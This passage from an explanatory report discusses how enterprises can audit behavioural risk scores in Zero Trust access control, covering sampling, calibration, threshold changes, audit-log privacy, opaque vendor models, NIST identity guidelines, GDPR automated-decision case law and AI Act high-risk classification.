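Reviewing mainly high-scoring requests saves much of this work. If attacks make up 1 in 100,000 allowed requests, and half of those attacks are among the 1 per cent of requests with the highest risk scores, then 1 in 2,000 requests in that group is an attack. Reviewers then need to check 6,000 requests instead of 300,000 to find an attack, but they still learn nothing about the half with lower scores.

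Staged attacks can be used to estimate recall, but the estimate is imprecise when there are only a few of them. If the system detects 27 out of 30, the measured recall is 90 per cent, but the true rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be from 73 to 98 per cent. The enterprise has to mark staged attacks in the log, or they will end up in the training data and in the count of real incidents.

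### Groups, probabilities and changed thresholds

Comparing false alarm rates between groups takes many requests from many people. Suppose 200 legitimate requests from employees who use dictation software raise 16 false alarms, and 200 from their colleagues raise eight. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about once in 11 comparisons. With 1,000 requests from each group and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 5,000 comparisons. But if all the dictation requests came from ten people, one person with an unusual laptop could account for the difference. The auditor should therefore compare people as well as requests.

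The comparison also requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is sensitive information. NIST (2025) recommends using data the organisation already has, such as region or age, rather than collecting more. Its suggested measures for identity checks include a failure rate adjusted for suspected fraud. For access decisions, this adjustment would be circular if the suspicion came from the score being audited, because every refusal could then count as justified.

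Calibration is easiest to check on refusals. In the example with selective labels, only 7 per cent of the refused requests were attacks, so a model that had given them an average probability of 60 per cent would be badly calibrated. For allowed requests, the auditor can add up the predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number of attacks found. If the total is 500 and the enterprise knows of six, either the model overestimates the risk or nearly all the attacks remain undiscovered, and the auditor can't tell which from the count.

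A change to a threshold deserves its own review because its benefits are much easier to see than its harms. If the scores in EAZTF's simulation follow a bell curve, raising its challenge threshold from 50 to 60 would cut challenges to normal requests from about 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and complaints would almost stop. The share of mimicry attacks that escape a challenge would rise from about 7 to about 35 per cent, but the help desk would not notice. Before such a change, the enterprise can replay a month of stored requests and staged attacks at the new threshold and record how many get a different response. The record should also state who approved the change and why.

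### The log as a surveillance record

An audit log like this is intrusive. The user in EAZTF's example makes 201 requests an hour, which comes to about 350,000 log entries over a year of 220 eight-hour days. Each entry records a time, device, location and resource, so a manager could work out when someone takes breaks, visits a clinic or reads the staff handbook's page on resigning. Rose and colleagues advise enterprises to collect as much information as possible about their devices, networks and communications to improve security, which conflicts with protecting privacy.

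The log also helps attackers. It contains months of a user's habits, the scores they produced and which requests the system allowed, so someone planning to imitate a colleague could study the log instead of watching her for days.

Replacing names with codes and giving the key to a separate team makes casual snooping harder, but the data still isn't anonymous, because a person's devices, working hours and files can identify them. The enterprise should also record every search of the log and bar managers from using the log to assess performance.

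Deleting entries early protects people better but limits the audit. Suppose the enterprise keeps full records of challenges and refusals for a year, but deletes those of allowed requests after 90 days, except for a random 1 per cent. That is enough for sampling, but if an attack comes to light after six months, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the full record of any particular malicious request that was allowed still exists. The enterprise may therefore be justified in keeping records for payroll and similar resources longer than those for the staff calendar.

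### When the vendor keeps the model secret

Many enterprises buy their risk scores and cannot see the weights behind them. The *SAFE-AI Full Report*, from the US research organisation MITRE, similarly argues that because large language models cost so much to train, most organisations will run models from elsewhere, with little or no means of determining the risks.

An enterprise can still run several tests when a vendor keeps the workings of its system secret. Staged attacks, sampled reviews and comparisons between groups need only the requests and the responses. The enterprise can also send the vendor the same few hundred stored requests every week. If their scores change and the vendor has not announced a new version, something in the vendor's system has changed. This test works only if the service accepts stored requests and does not mix in live data of its own.

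Replay, however, depends on the vendor. Once the vendor retires version 7, nobody else can check how Alice got a score of 90. A contract can require the vendor to keep each version working for as long as the customer keeps its records, and to let an independent examiner inspect the model under a duty of confidentiality. Documentation helps to plan such an inspection but can't replace it. In July 2026, NIST published draft templates for documenting models and datasets, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026).

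### NIST's rules for machine learning in identity systems

For identity systems, some disclosure by vendors is already a formal requirement. SP 800-63-4, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025, covers how online services establish who someone is, check at each login that it is the same person, and pass the result to other services. Federal agencies must apply its risk process to all their online services, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the web version of the relevant chapter. Four provisions apply to every use of machine learning in an identity system:

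- Organisations must document all uses and disclose them to those who rely on the system. If a login service uses a learned model, every service that bases access decisions on its information has to know.
- They must tell users of their technology how they trained the model, what the training data were, how often they update the model, and the results of all their tests.
- They must carry out and document a privacy risk assessment for the personal data involved.
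- They should evaluate risks with NIST's own framework for AI.

The last provision is only a recommendation, although Mondaq's *Natural Intelligence NIST Releases Draft Guidelines for Government Contractor Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* shows that it was mandatory in the draft. The framework is also changing, as NIST notes on the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

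The guidelines mention risk scoring as an optional extra control, for instance to make users prove their identity again when a login looks suspicious. An organisation that adds it must assess and document how the scoring affects privacy, legitimate users and resistance to attacks. The organisation must also offer a way to complain. If an algorithm helps to handle complaints, staff must be available to overrule it.

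None of the four provisions requires a record detailed enough to reconstruct a single decision, and none requires the vendor to reveal its weights. It is also unclear how much of a Zero Trust system the guidelines cover. A score for a suspicious login clearly belongs to an identity system, but a score based on how many staff records someone opens after logging in may not.

### Who makes an automated decision?

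In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to a person who is refused access. Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can obtain a copy of their data and, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

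Two EU Court of Justice (CJEU) judgments on credit scores interpret these articles. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency, concerns scores that one company calculates and another uses. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the agency itself makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score. Article 22 then binds the agency as well as the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

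A security vendor could be in the same position as the credit agency. If an employer's policy engine refuses everyone the vendor scores as high-risk, the vendor arguably makes the decision, if the refusal has a significant enough effect. The argument is weaker if the score is one signal among many and the others can outweigh it. In SCHUFA, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out. Each access system would therefore probably need its own assessment.

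A system with a help desk can still fall under Article 22. The article lists human intervention among the safeguards for automated decisions, which implies that a decision can be automated even if a person can review it afterwards.

### What counts as an explanation in law?

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how the assessment worked, and the information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

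The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. Telling a user that a denied access request would have been allowed from a registered device is an explanation of this type.

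The words "actually applied" probably exclude explanations of a substitute model, which EAZTF appears to provide. A company that used such a system to refuse someone access would have trouble showing that the explanation described the procedure behind the refusal.

Checking an explanation requires more information than the explanation contains. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to have the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt this as the standard for what she had to receive. But a supervisory authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, and a complete decision record would let it replay the decision, which the person who was refused access cannot do.

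A company that considers information too sensitive to give to the person because it contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The same procedure protects data about third parties, which matters for scores that compare an employee with her colleagues. The judgment doesn't address the argument that an explanation would help attackers, although a company could try to claim its detection rules as a trade secret.

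### Is a temporary refusal significant enough?

These rights to an explanation and to contest the decision depend on how significantly it affects the person, and neither judgment deals with someone who loses access for an hour. The GDPR's introductory text gives two examples of significant decisions, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment. These decide whether someone gets a loan or a job, whereas Alice can usually try again the next day.

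CK's case doesn't show that a decision with a small effect falls under Article 22, even though her contract was worth only €10 a month. The Austrian court's questions presupposed an automated decision under that article, and the CJEU answered them without examining how much the refusal had affected her.

The length of a refusal alone is probably a poor guide to whether it qualifies. A challenge that takes half a minute is very unlikely to qualify. An afternoon without the code repository probably doesn't qualify either if Alice has other work and keeps her pay. The case is much stronger for a courier who is paid per delivery and loses access to the app for a week. Even a short refusal could have serious consequences if it made someone miss a legal deadline, or if a manager treated it as evidence of misconduct. Repeated short refusals are harder to classify, because each is trivial but together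 they may take up a good part of someone's working time.

Whatever the answer, Alice can ask for the personal data in the log, because the general right of access in Article 15 does not depend on how significant a decision was. In CK's case, the CJEU treated the credit profile the company had generated as something CK could request under this right. The same reasoning should cover a risk score, subject to the rights of others. But Alice may not have a right to have the score explained or to contest the refusal.

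### Does workplace access scoring count as high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. In employment, these are systems used for recruitment, for decisions on the terms of employment, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

Behavioural access scoring monitors and evaluates what employees do, so the wording could cover it. But its purpose is to stop intruders, not to manage staff. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support excluding it in one respect, because they classify a system by its provider's intended purpose. For employment, the draft focuses on whether the system materially influences decisions about workers, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission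 publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. A score that only triggers security-key challenges therefore probably falls outside the category.

Using the same score for other purposes could bring it into the employment category. Suppose a vendor offers a report that ranks employees by risk so that managers can decide whom to discipline or dismiss. That is an employment purpose, and under the draft it remains one even if a manager makes the final decision. The European Commission would assess separate scoring and reporting modules as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. Insider-threat systems are a borderline case because a security team that withdraws someone's access and interviews them may be responding to an attack, but the outcome can end that person's employment.

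The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour, location or movements, and most behavioural baselines fit that definition. A behavioural score with an employment purpose is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

Critical infrastructure is another high-risk area, and it may include ZT-DAC, the system for solar plants and batteries. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft distinguishes between components that directly protect infrastructure from physical harm and components that serve cybersecurity. An access score would normally serve cybersecurity, but a system that refuses dangerous commands to a battery could arguably do both.

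The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the guidelines will not be legally binding. A court could interpret "monitoring behaviour" more broadly than the Commission does.

The duties for high-risk employment systems apply from 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them without changing their substance, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. An enterprise whose access score might qualify as high-risk would benefit from keeping full decision records before that date, since it cannot reconstruct missing ones later.
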